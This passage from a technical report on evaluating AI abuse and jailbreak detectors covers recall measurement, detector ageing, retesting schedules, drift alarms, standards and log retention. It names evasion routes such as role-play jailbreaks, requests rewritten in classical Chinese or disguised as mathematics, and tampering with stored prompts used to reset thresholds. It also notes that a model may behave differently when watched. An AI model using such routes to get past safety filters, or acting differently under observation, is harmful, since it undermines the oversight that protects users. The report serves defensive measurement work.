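Microsoft found the extracted behaviours comparable to those security experts produced, but published no error rates for the coverage decisions. Mistakes in those decisions could do the most damage, since a team may stop looking at an attack once it is marked as covered. The workflow compares descriptions and never runs the detectors. A detector with a matching description may still apply to a narrower set of cases, or depend on data that some customers don't collect. Microsoft therefore recommends that experts check the results and that teams simulate the attacks.

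#### Writing detectors from reports

Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* tests whether AI agents can go further and write a working detector. It uses 37 public threat reports from Microsoft and three other companies, with the attacks simulated in a closed environment. An agent has to find the relevant report, identify the techniques, explore the recorded data and write a rule that finds the attack. It earns credit for the intermediate steps as well as the final rule.

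Three versions of Claude scored highest on a set of 50 tasks, from 0.624 to 0.685 out of 1. These scores include the intermediate steps, so they aren't the share of attacks that the rules caught. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones would probably do better.

Scores varied by task, averaging 0.585 for attacks on Linux computers, 0.517 for a system that manages cloud applications and 0.282 for wider cloud infrastructure, where the agents had to connect evidence from several sources. AI services have a similar problem when abuse is spread over many accounts, as in the dating fraud. Removing the agents' threat intelligence tools lowered scores by up to 0.150, mostly by making the final rules worse. Written advice from human experts closed about a third of the gap between a small model and a much larger one.

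Microsoft chose only reports whose attacks it could simulate faithfully. That is reasonable for a benchmark with known answers, but it leaves out cases that are hard to reproduce. The dating fraud would be hard to reproduce because much of the deception happened outside the conversations with Claude.

#### Generating artificial attack records

A team may have a description of an attack but no recording of it. Microsoft tried to produce the missing data by having language models write the log entries that an attack would leave on a computer. It compared two methods on three collections of recorded attacks. One method used a series of expert-written prompts. The other used three agents in a loop, where one wrote the entries, one criticised them and one suggested improvements.

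The measure was recall. Unlike a detector's recall, it was the share of expected log entries that the model produced. If a real attack left 20 entries and the model wrote recognisable versions of 16, recall would be 80%. Another language model judged the matches loosely, accepting a program's name without its full location. Prompts alone gave inconsistent results. The three-agent loop did much better on all three collections, especially with models that reason before answering.

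Even the better entries differed from real ones in details such as file locations and commands. A detector might therefore catch an artificial attack because of an unrealistic detail, or miss it because the entry lacks a detail the rule needs. Microsoft also tried training a model with rewards for matching real logs, which looked promising but would need much more labelled data. Microsoft presents artificial logs as a supplement to attacks run in a laboratory. An AI service that generates artificial jailbreaks from a threat report should also treat them as a supplement, and report recall on them separately from recall on real attacks.

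Running the attack is slower but gives more reliable records. When a researcher disclosed flaws in a common printing system in September 2024, staff at Elastic, a security software company, obtained a working demonstration of the attack, ran it on vulnerable machines and wrote detection rules based on what they saw (Elastic, 2025). The rules caught all 33 of their attempts. By the rule of three, the miss rate for similar attempts is probably below 9%. But the people who wrote the rules also made the attempts, so the result is weak evidence that the rules would catch attackers who use the flaws differently.

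### Why a company's own cases overstate recall

Suppose 1,000 accounts abuse a service during a year and its detector flags 300 of them, a recall of 30%. Investigators follow up the flags and find 50 linked accounts that the detector missed. Separately, victims, researchers and other companies report 60 abusive accounts. If outsiders are equally likely to notice flagged and unflagged accounts, the detector will have flagged about 18 of those 60, and the other 42 or so will be new to the company.

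| Accounts used to measure recall | Number | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found through the company's own flags and follow-up | 350 | 300 | 86% |
| All accounts known to the company | 392 | 300 | 77% |
| Reported by outsiders | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| All abusive accounts (unknown to the company) | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The company's own cases make the detector look almost three times as good as it is. Adding the outside cases to them barely helps, because the company's cases outnumber them. Using the outside cases alone gives the right answer, but there are only 60 of them, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 43%.

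Outside cases can also be misleading. If a flag leads to an immediate ban, the account may never harm anyone who could report it. Suppose outsiders report 6% of the unflagged accounts but only 2% of the flagged ones. They would report 42 unflagged and 6 flagged accounts, so recall would appear to be 12.5% when it is actually 30%. Outsiders are also more likely to notice abuse with visible victims, such as a scam that draws hundreds of complaints, and may never hear about someone quietly using a model to plan a weapon.

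Leads from other companies are probably the best evidence, if those companies found the attackers on their own. Anthropic began investigating a Kenyan influence operation after OpenAI shared a tip about people who had returned to its service after being banned. OpenAI's discovery didn't depend on whether Anthropic's detectors had flagged the same people. OpenAI also began investigating a scam network in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp.

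To use such a lead as a test, the company has to check what its detectors had flagged before the lead arrived. Later flags don't count, since staff may have adjusted the detectors or started watching the accounts.

Published reports include few cases that began with outside tips. Of the nine influence operations Anthropic reported, two began with outside tips, two with internal detections and five with the company's own investigations. Recall measured on those two outside cases could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Estimating it to within ten percentage points could take nearly 100 independent cases. A company will probably have to combine several years of cases, or pool them with other companies, and should publish the number of cases beside the percentage. Counting accounts instead of operations would give a larger sample but not much more information, because one attacker's accounts tend to behave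 alike.

### Measuring coverage and delay

Four measures show how well a company turns threat intelligence into tests:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of known techniques tested | Relevant techniques with a recorded test of the current detector, divided by all relevant techniques on a named version of the list |
| Days from report to test | Time between the company receiving a report and first running its detector on the reported behaviour |
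| Days from test to fix | Time between a failed test and the release of a version that passes without too many false positives |
| Recall on externally found cases | Cases flagged before the outside tip arrived, divided by all externally found cases |

The two delays help explain how much abuse gets through. Suppose attackers use a new method 20 times a day and the detector catches 10% of these attacks. If the company takes 5 days to run a test and another 14 to release a fix, the detector will miss about 342 attacks in the meantime. Measuring the delays separately shows where time can be saved, since automating the reading of reports could save at most 5 of the 19 days.

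Averages can hide the slowest cases. If a company tested four reports after 3, 5, 8 and 12 days and has left a fifth untested for 60 days, the average for completed tests is only 7 days. The company should also report how many cases are still open and how old they are.

These measures count time from when a report arrives, which may be long after the attack began. Anthropic observed the dating fraud in April and published its account in September. A company that learned of the case from the published report and tested for it within three days would still have been about five months behind the attackers. Anthropic also shared its findings directly with other AI companies, which can shorten this delay. Companies should therefore record the date of the earliest known activity as well as the date of the report.

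#### Why technique coverage is not recall

A company can test its detector on every technique on its list and still miss most attacks, partly because a technique counts as tested even if the detector fails the test. The company could also report the share of techniques on which recall reaches a set level, such as 80%, but that would still give rare and common techniques equal weight.

For example, suppose a detector covers nine of ten techniques, or 90%. It catches 80% of the attacks that use each of those nine and none that use the tenth technique. If the nine make up only 40% of attacks, overall recall is 0.4 × 80%, or 32%.

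Attackers use some techniques far more often than others. Among the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 69% used Claude to develop attack tools such as malware, while 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. But weighting techniques only by frequency would give too little weight to some of the most dangerous attackers. The accounts that moved through networks had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

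The number of techniques an attacker uses is also a poor guide to danger. The attacker with the maximum risk score of 100 used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many. The highest-scoring attacker had built a system in which Claude carried out much of a spying campaign by itself. A company could have a test for each of the 30 techniques and still have none for the way the attacker combined them.

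## Studies over time: how fast detectors age and how often to re-test

A new threat report is an obvious reason to retest a detector. But attackers also change their methods without anyone reporting it, so a team needs to know how quickly recall falls when the detector isn't updated. Few researchers have followed detectors over time. The most detailed study of jailbreak detectors found that they slowly got worse on familiar kinds of attack and failed almost completely on new ones.

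### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks using only the first month's data, then ran it on the other nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They compared this fixed detector with two that they retrained every week. One learned from human labels for every prompt. For the other, the current version labelled each week's new prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels as if they were correct.

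| Detector | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter false-positive rate, weekly retraining cut misses from 4.2% to 0.3%. Piet and colleagues found that monthly retraining worked just as well where they compared the two. In the last month of data, both schedules reached 99.7% with self-labelling, while the fixed detector had fallen to 94.5%.

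The interval mattered more when the detector started with only one week of human labels. Without retraining, that detector had a recall of 98.0% at a 1% false-positive rate and 95.5% at 0.3%.

| Labels used for retraining | False-positive rate | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Human | 0.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| The detector's own | 1% | 97.5% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
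| The detector's own | 0.3% | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |

The retraining interval made almost no difference when the detector learned from human labels. When it learned from its own labels, it did worse at the 1% rate than if the researchers had not retrained it, and longer intervals widened the gap. Each figure comes from a single training run, so self-labelling may not have harmed the detector, only failed to improve it.

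Piet and colleagues also tested the weekly self-labelled detector on two families of automatically generated attacks that were absent from the data. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model, the detector caught 10% of one family and 14% of the other. Weekly retraining couldn't prevent these misses because the detector had no examples of these attacks to learn from.

The study's data are three years old and contain only single-message attacks. To simulate use, the researchers drew about 3,000 of the jailbreaks, ten a day, from 76 prompts on a jailbreak-sharing website, favouring those with many votes or a recent surge of votes. The measured drift is therefore largely a change in the popularity of those public prompts. No attacker in the study knew about the detector or tried to get around it, and the researchers averaged misses over 28 days, so a week with 20% missed and three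 weeks with none would appear as 5%. Both limits make detectors appear to age more slowly than they may on a live service.

### Fifteen gaps in a few months

More recent evidence comes from a filter that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, put into production on March 30, 2026. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report that by June the company had found 15 kinds of attack or harmful content that required an update, or one or two a week. They published results for six, using F1 on a scale from 0 to 100:

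| Threat | March version | After the update for that threat |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 73 | 97 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 22 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 99 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84 | 98 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58 | 97 |

These scores don't measure how fast the filter aged, because Sangfor chose the threats after seeing the filter fail on them. People presumably asked chatbots for gambling help before March, so some of the 15 were old gaps that somebody had just noticed. The count still helps with scheduling re-tests, because it shows how often one company's test set needed new material.

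Re-running public benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. The March version scored between 77 and 94 on six of them, and the latest version scored between 77 and 95.

A test containing only attacks would also have been misleading, because the March version caught 97% of role-play jailbreaks but flagged 67% of harmless role-play prompts. On gambling, it had the opposite problem and caught only 43% of harmful requests.

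### What malware researchers learned earlier

Malware researchers have studied detector ageing for longer. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that many published results for Android malware detectors were too high because the tests mixed old and new apps. An extended version (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. One well-known detector had an F1 of 0.85 with a random split of the apps, but 0.47 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on those from later years.

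Kan and colleagues also require harmless and malicious test items to come from the same period. Otherwise a detector can score well by distinguishing old software from new. A test that combined jailbreaks from 2023 with harmless prompts from 2026 would have this flaw.

Detectors don't always decline steadily as they age. In *LAMDA* (2025), detectors trained on Android apps from 2013 and 2014 had higher F1 scores in 2019–2022 than in 2018. Two measurements are therefore a poor basis for predicting when a detector will become unusable.

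A detector's false-positive rate can rise well above its target while its AUROC stays high. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) follows a malware detector trained on three months of data, with a threshold meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In two later months the actual rate was 0.35% and 0.62%, although AUROC never fell below 0.9986. Malware families missing from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the detector caught 70% to 96% of these, compared with 97% to 99% of familiar ones.

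Monthly retraining raised recall in the last two months from 96.2% to 99.5%. On another collection of malware, a detector's recall barely changed in four months, so a retraining interval that suits one service may be unnecessarily short for another.

### Why retraining doesn't replace re-testing

Re-testing measures how well a detector works and may show that it doesn't need retraining. A team that does retrain should re-test afterward, since the new version may be worse. This is especially important if the detector supplies its own labels.

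Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 familiar attacks, then 20 of 200 attacks of a new kind. It has labelled 920 of the 1,200 attacks as attacks and the other 280 as harmless. If the next version learns these labels perfectly, its recall measured against them is 100% (920 / 920), but its real recall is 77% (920 / 1,200).

The test would even penalise an improvement. If the next version somehow learned to catch the 180 new attacks that the old one missed, the test would count them as false alarms because it uses the old labels.

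*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a production filter for AI agents, also notes that disagreements between a trial version and the version in use are good leads for an investigator. Calculating error rates, however, requires known or independently judged examples.

Piet and colleagues could tell that self-labelling had worked because they also had human labels. A company with only the detector's labels could not have told the successful run, with 99.8% recall, from the unsuccessful one, with 96.3%.

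When attacks are changing, a detector that trains on its own wrong predictions reinforces them, a failure malware researchers call "self-poisoning" (*ADAPT*, 2025; *LFreeDA*, 2025). *MORPH* (2024) reports one case in which such training lowered an earlier malware detector's F1 by 2.65%. Training only on the prompts a detector is least certain about doesn't solve the problem. When Piet and colleagues kept only the least certain half of each week's data, recall fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below that of the detector they never retrained.

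Some independent labels can come from automated systems. Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests a suspected jailbreak by its effect. If a prompt has drawn a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful request inside it with ten others and checks whether a model answers those too. It caught 51% and 79% of the effective attacks in the two unfamiliar families, compared with 10% and 14% for the retrained detector. At a 1% false-positive rate, it is too inaccurate to supply labels without human checks, but it could find new attacks for a test set.

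Before releasing each retrained filter, Sangfor checks that it reaches an F1 of 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. Small losses could still add up over several updates, although the score on classical Chinese stayed at about 96.

### How many attacks a re-test needs

Suppose a team measures recall in two rounds, using *n* different labelled attacks each time, and the true recall is *r*<sub>1</sub> in the first round and *r*<sub>2</sub> in the second. If the attacks are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

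*SE* = √( [*r*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>) + *r*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *r*<sub>2</sub>)] / *n* )

The usual planning rule is that a real change should be at least 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. Solving for *n* gives:

*n* = 2.8² × [*r*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>) + *r*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *r*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>)²

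For a fall from 90% to 80%, this is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196. The team therefore needs about 200 attacks in each round. Solving the same equation for *r*<sub>2</sub> gives the smallest fall that a team can reliably detect between two weekly averages, starting from 90%:

| Labelled attacks each week | Smallest fall the team can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 50 | 22 points, to 68% |
| 100 | 15 points, to 75% |
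| 200 | 10 points, to 80% |
| 500 | 6 points, to 84% |
| 1,000 | 4 points, to 86% |

Comparing each week with the previous one is a poor way to detect slow ageing. Piet and colleagues' fixed detector declined by an average of about 0.14 percentage points a week, and detecting a change that small would take more than 20,000 labelled attacks every week. Comparing the last month with the first would detect the whole decline with fewer than 200 attacks from each month.

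#### When 200 attacks are worth fewer

Many test attacks are variations on each other. If 200 attacks consist of ten variations on each of 20 techniques, and results within a technique have a correlation of 0.3, the set gives only as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 54, independent attacks. The smallest detectable fall is then about 21 points instead of 10.

Rolling averages create a similar problem. A 28-day average updated weekly shares three-quarters of its data with the previous figure, so the formula above doesn't apply to consecutive points. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an alarm's three overlapping windows of ten prompts, with 30 entries in total, provide only about as much information as 11 independent prompts.

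Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, weekly testing would produce two or three a year even if recall never changed. A team can avoid most wasted effort by repeating the test on a new batch of attacks after any worrying result, before it retrains anything.

#### Using the same attacks twice

A regression set lets the team compare two versions on identical items, which can reveal smaller changes. Suppose the old version catches 180 of 200 attacks and the new one catches 170. If the new version missed 12 attacks that the old one caught, and caught 2 that the old one missed, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. If those numbers were 30 and 20, the net loss would still be 10, but chance could reasonably explain it. The team should keep the result for every item, not just the total.

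*BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of detectors, uses paired tests of this kind and groups jailbreaks that share a base prompt. It also compares each detector's results with those from a run about six months earlier, but the scoring and test settings changed between the two runs, so some of any difference may come from those changes. A team can avoid this by re-running the old detector with the new scoring and settings.

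Re-running an unchanged detector on an unchanged test set shows only whether the software still works. To measure ageing, the team needs fresh attacks, and how quickly it can collect them limits how often a re-test is useful. On the example service, where 10,000 random requests contain about one attack, a team reviewing 10,000 requests a day would need more than six months to find 200 attacks. The team can plant attacks at any time, but only ones that use methods it already knows.

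Detecting a change in the false positive rate requires much larger samples, though harmless traffic is plentiful. Detecting an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 harmless items in each round of testing.

### Calendars, alarms and events

A team can re-test on fixed dates, when a statistical alarm goes off, or after a particular event. These approaches find different problems:

| Reason for re-testing | What it catches | What it misses |
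|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | Slow decline that nobody has reported | Sudden failures between tests, and methods missing from the test set |
| Drift alarm | Traffic that looks unlike past traffic | New attacks that look ordinary or resemble old ones |
| Event | Effects of a known new technique, model, threshold or incident | Changes that nobody notices or reports |

#### How well drift alarms work

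Drift alarms can reduce how often detectors need retraining. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) reports 400 experiments with malware classifiers. Classifiers retrained only after an alarm were nearly as accurate as those retrained on a fixed schedule, and they needed fewer retrainings. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found similar results. These alarms compared successive batches of malware, but in an AI service's traffic, where perhaps one request in 10,000 is an attack, a new kind of attack would barely change the overall statistics.

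Qian and colleagues tested two alarms for new jailbreak methods. They held out one of 11 attack methods at a time and checked whether each alarm flagged it as new. One alarm used only recent prompts and detected 46% of the unseen methods, while the other accumulated evidence over the whole stream and detected 65%. Neither produced a false positive in 1,835 streams that each contained a single known method. The alarms mostly missed methods that resembled a known one.

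Those streams contained only attack prompts, so a live service would first have to separate attacks from other prompts. Using only flagged prompts would leave out attacks the detector misses. Monitoring all prompts from a suspicious account would be better, because a new attack could then reach the alarm even if the detector didn't flag it.

An alarm may also miss harmful text because the text looks normal. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) proposes a filter that updates itself to deal with new attacks. When Ming and colleagues tried it on Sangfor's six threats, its anomaly alarm flagged no examples of either kind of misinformation, and only 20% to 60% of the examples for the other four threats. Sangfor mostly learns about such gaps from customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through.

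The detector's own uncertainty is an even weaker warning sign, because the attacks that detectors missed in Biswas's tests had scores close to zero. Changes in the number of flags are worth watching, but they have too many possible causes to prove that recall has fallen, as the mathematical analysis showed.

#### Why a new model should trigger a test

Some detectors read the internal signals of the model they protect, so updating the model can change their scores. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested this on 16 updates of public language models. They kept each detector and its threshold fixed and made 18 main comparisons, starting from a false-positive rate of about 1%.

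The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Recall also rose in that case, from 40% to 79%, so a team that measured only recall would have seen the update as an improvement. Another update cut recall from 74% to 37%, but customers would probably have complained less because it also removed nearly all the false alarms. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison.

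Eight of the ten large increases came from a group of updates that mostly turned a base model into a chat model, which is a bigger change than most services make. In the other group, where updates were more routine, three of nine comparisons crossed the same limits. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters. But the test takes few enough resources to run after every update.

Resetting the threshold using 1,000 stored harmless prompts restored the false-positive rate without new labels, but it didn't restore recall. The stored prompts need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the reset detector caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

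A model update calls for a re-test of any detector that reads the model's answers, because the answers can change, and the detector's scores with them. The update doesn't change the scores of a detector that reads only users' prompts. Any change of threshold also calls for a re-test.

#### When a fixed date is too slow

New techniques and incidents should prompt a test right away, without waiting for the next scheduled one. If a technique appears at a random time, the next monthly test is about 15 days away on average, and it will show whether the detector misses the technique only if somebody has added it to the test set. Sangfor's automated process produces an update in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when its staff did the work by hand. If a company can fix a detector in a day, most of the delay could come from waiting for the scheduled test.

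### A schedule for re-testing

No study has compared re-testing schedules directly. The evidence concerns how detectors age and how often to retrain them, so any schedule requires some judgement. This one would suit a large service:

| When | What to test | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before releasing a new detector, threshold or underlying model | Recall and false positives on the regression set, and false positives on stored harmless traffic | Evidence for model updates that affect the detector's inputs; direct reasoning for the rest |
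| Within two working days of a credible new technique or an incident | At least 30 examples, with similar harmless items | Evidence that new gaps appear often; judgement for the two days |
| Every week | Number of flags and the share that reviewers confirm | Judgement |
| Every month | Recall on at least 200 fresh attacks, and the false-positive rate on recent traffic | Calculation for the 200; indirect evidence for the month |
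| Every three months | Pooled samples of unflagged traffic, tests with skilled attackers, and reviewers' own recall | Judgement |

Thirty examples are enough for an urgent first test. If the detector catches all of them, the rule of three puts its miss rate on similar attacks below about 10%. If it catches only a few, the team knows the detector needs a fix and can collect more examples while working on one.

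Monthly re-testing has the best support among the fixed schedules. In Piet and colleagues' last month of data, monthly retraining did about as well as weekly retraining, and the malware detector's false-positive rate changed noticeably from one month to another. Each monthly report should show the new result beside the previous month's and the oldest comparable one.

The 200 attacks are enough for one overall figure. A team that wants to detect a ten-point fall separately for jailbreaks, prompt injections and account abuse needs about 200 of each. If it can collect only 50 of each a month, it should combine four months of attacks before checking for a fall that size, and rely on event-based tests in the meantime.

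## What standards and practitioners say should be logged

A monthly re-test is useful only if its record lets later testers compare results fairly. Standards bodies increasingly ask AI services to keep such records, but they leave the choice of measures and dates almost entirely to the service. A draft from OWASP, the software-security non-profit, would also keep the text of most missed attacks out of the logs, so nobody could find those attacks later.

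### What practitioners told NIST

The US standards agency NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines notes from the workshops with a review of 87 papers.

The only barrier they list that is specific to security monitoring is that a model may behave differently when watched. This concerns misbehaviour by the model, not attacks by users. They list most other security problems as difficulties that affect all monitoring, such as confusion about where to report incidents and weak incentives to share them. Participants also said that many organisations don't monitor for breaches of their terms of service.

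The finding most relevant to missed attacks is that participants reported a lack of good "ground truth", meaning reliably labelled items for checking a system's decisions. It comes under a different heading, whether a system keeps working as intended. Rao and colleagues quote Dolin and colleagues, who describe ground-truth labels for live systems as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A service that wants to count the attacks its detector misses faces this problem.

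When participants discussed how often to monitor, they mostly asked questions. They asked whether monitoring should be triggered by events or follow a calendar, and whether "continuous" monitoring has to be continuous. Rao and colleagues list the right frequency as an open question, so a service can't cite them to justify testing its detector monthly or only once a year.

A survey like this can establish that practitioners have run into a problem, but not how common the problem is or whether a remedy works. NIST invited the participants in the two smaller workshops, and the third was for members of its own AI consortium. Nobody recorded the meetings, so the quotations come from notes. Missed attacks received little attention, but that may reflect who attended and what the moderators asked. The literature review stops in June 2025, so it predates most of the detector studies from 2026.

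### OWASP's requirements for detectors

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is a list of requirements that an auditor can check one by one. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements at three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most systems in production, and level 3 for systems that must withstand sophisticated attacks.

A draft from early 2026 lists requirements that OWASP has considered for detectors. The requirements numbered 11 below come from its chapter *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, and those numbered 13 come from *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*.

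| Draft requirement | Level | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| 11.1.2 | 1 | Run a version-controlled set of tests, including jailbreaks, on every model update |
| 13.6.1 | 1 | Continuously monitor models' accuracy, precision, recall and F1 |
| 11.6.2 | 2 | Set thresholds using both clean and adversarial items, and document the false-positive rate |
| 11.10.2 | 2 | Measure miss rates separately for groups such as types of language or content |
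| 13.6.6 | 2 | Keep versions of baseline results and review them "at an appropriate frequency" |
| 11.6.4 | 3 | Periodically test detectors with current attacks, including some designed to evade them |
| 11.6.5 | 3 | Log detection metrics and periodically re-evaluate them against updated threat intelligence |

Version 1.0 may word these requirements differently, and it moved monitoring from chapter 13 to chapter 12, so a company that cites a requirement should include the version number, as OWASP advises.

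Requirement 11.6.5 comes closest to a rule that detectors be re-tested regularly as attackers change their methods. But it belongs to a section on poisoned inputs, such as tampered documents and tool outputs, so it fits prompt-injection detectors better than detectors of account abuse. A company aiming for level 2 could skip it. Its term "periodically" is also vague, so a company could re-test every three years and still claim to comply.

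Item 13.6.1, which calls for continuous monitoring of recall, is at level 1. Companies can't measure recall from unlabelled traffic alone, so the figure would have to come from a labelled test set or a reviewed sample. A record that doesn't state which was used could mislead readers even if it satisfies an auditor.

The separate miss rates in 11.10.2 are among the most useful measures in the draft, because an average can hide a failure on one subject, as it did on code in *PIDS-Bench*.

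Another OWASP guide, the AI Exchange, covers logs in more detail. It suggests recording the input, the detection signals it triggered, the model version, the output and any filtering, within legal and privacy limits. It also recommends logging changes to safeguards, so that a team investigating a sudden fall in flags can check whether someone changed a threshold that day. The guide suggests adding the new attack to the tests and reconsidering thresholds after an incident, but it doesn't recommend any particular threshold or error rate.

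The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives different advice on timing. It tells companies that build AI applications to conduct assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. That advice covers assessments in general, and a year would be far too long to wait between tests of a detector, given that Sangfor found one or two gaps a week in its filter.

In a draft, Open Security Architecture, which publishes reusable security designs, instead calls for tracking detectors' performance continuously. Its measures include the number of alerts, the miss rate on simulated attacks, and a "true positive rate" based on analysts' feedback. If the analysts read only alerts, their feedback measures precision, not the true-positive rate (recall). A service that copied this wording into its records could report the wrong measure.

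### What the law requires

Recent laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) focus on published plans and incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duities from January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

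Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it may not include a general chatbot.

None of these duties sets a minimum recall, a maximum false-positive rate or a testing interval for detectors. A developer could set these itself in its published framework, and an auditor could then check whether it had kept to them. Incident reports are less helpful for measuring how many attacks detectors miss, because a company can't report an attack that nobody noticed.

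### How private logs can hide missed attacks

OWASP's draft would leave the text of prompts and answers out of logs by default (13.1.1). The logs would record details of each request, such as the user, the time, the model version, a confidence score and the safety filter's decision. A company could store the full text only if it detected a security event, or if it had the user's explicit consent and a documented legal basis (13.1.8). Without that consent, the text of a missed attack would not be stored unless something else raised an alarm.

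This can make a better detector look worse. On the service with 10 million requests a day, the current detector catches 900 of 1,000 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms. Suppose a new detector would catch 880 of those 900 attacks and 90 of the 100 misses. It would also avoid 3,000 of the old false alarms but raise 5,000 on requests that the old detector passed. If the team has stored only flagged requests, it can replay only those:

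| | Old detector | New detector, replayed on flagged requests | New detector, on all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 900 | 880 | 970 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 6,999 | 11,999 |

The new detector catches more attacks and raises 20% more false alarms, but the replay wrongly suggests that it catches slightly fewer attacks and raises 30% fewer false alarms.

Still, there are good reasons for the draft's default. People type medical worries, passwords and trade secrets into chatbots, and anything a company stores can leak. Removing names doesn't solve this, because timestamps and details of someone's activity can help an outsider identify them, as Rao and colleagues report, citing Chan and colleagues. To keep the text of its 100 daily misses, the example service would also have to store the text of almost 10 million harmless requests each day.

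A service doesn't need all that text for most measurements, though. It can estimate its false-positive rate from a small sample and measure recall on planted attacks that contain no customer data. It needs a large store mainly to search past traffic for a newly discovered method. The table compares four policies over 30 days.

| What the service keeps | Requests with stored text | Misses among them, on average | Main use |
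|---|---|---|---|
| All text | 300 million | 3,000 | Searching for newly discovered attacks |
| Text of flagged requests | 327,000 | 0 | Measuring precision |
| Text of 10,000 random requests a day | 300,000 | 3 | Measuring false positives and limiting the possible number of misses |
| Scores and other metadata only | 0 | 0 | Studying thresholds and known abusive accounts |

The random sample contains slightly less text than the flagged requests, but only the sample can show what the detector missed. For a service that can't justify keeping every request, a small random sample is probably the best addition to the flagged requests it stores.

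#### Short retention

A service can keep all text but delete it after a fixed period. This limits the damage from a leak, but the company can check for past misses only if it learns of an attack before the relevant text is deleted. Anthropic's account of the dating-app fraud, for example, was published months after the event. A company that first learned of the fraud from that account and kept text for 30 days could check whether anyone was still using the method, but not whether its detector had missed the same fraud earlier. Companies should compare their retention period with the delays they have recorded between the start of an attack and the first report they received about it.

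#### Random samples

The service should select requests at random before the detector scores them. It can then let only a few reviewers read the text, and delete it once they have labelled it. Cloudflare's gateway, which carries requests between applications and AI models, already lets developers choose whether to store the text of each request. It still logs details such as the model and the number of tokens when the text isn't stored. A developer could store the text of a random one in 1,000 requests.

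OWASP's draft allows a company to log text with consent, but attackers are unlikely to consent. A sample of consenting users might therefore give a reasonable false-positive rate but make attacks look much rarer than they are.

#### Scores and fingerprints

A team can use stored scores to count how many past requests a different threshold would have flagged, but not how many of those requests were attacks. The scores become more useful when investigators identify an abusive account without the detector's help, because the team can then check whether the detector nearly flagged the account or scored it close to zero.

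OWASP's draft also suggests logging a hash of each input, a short code calculated from the text. If an outside researcher supplies an attack prompt, the team can calculate its hash and search the logs for exact copies. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so this search won't find reworded attacks. Hashes also don't completely protect the privacy of prompts, since someone with access to them can guess a short prompt, hash it and look for a match.

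### Leaving the data with the customer

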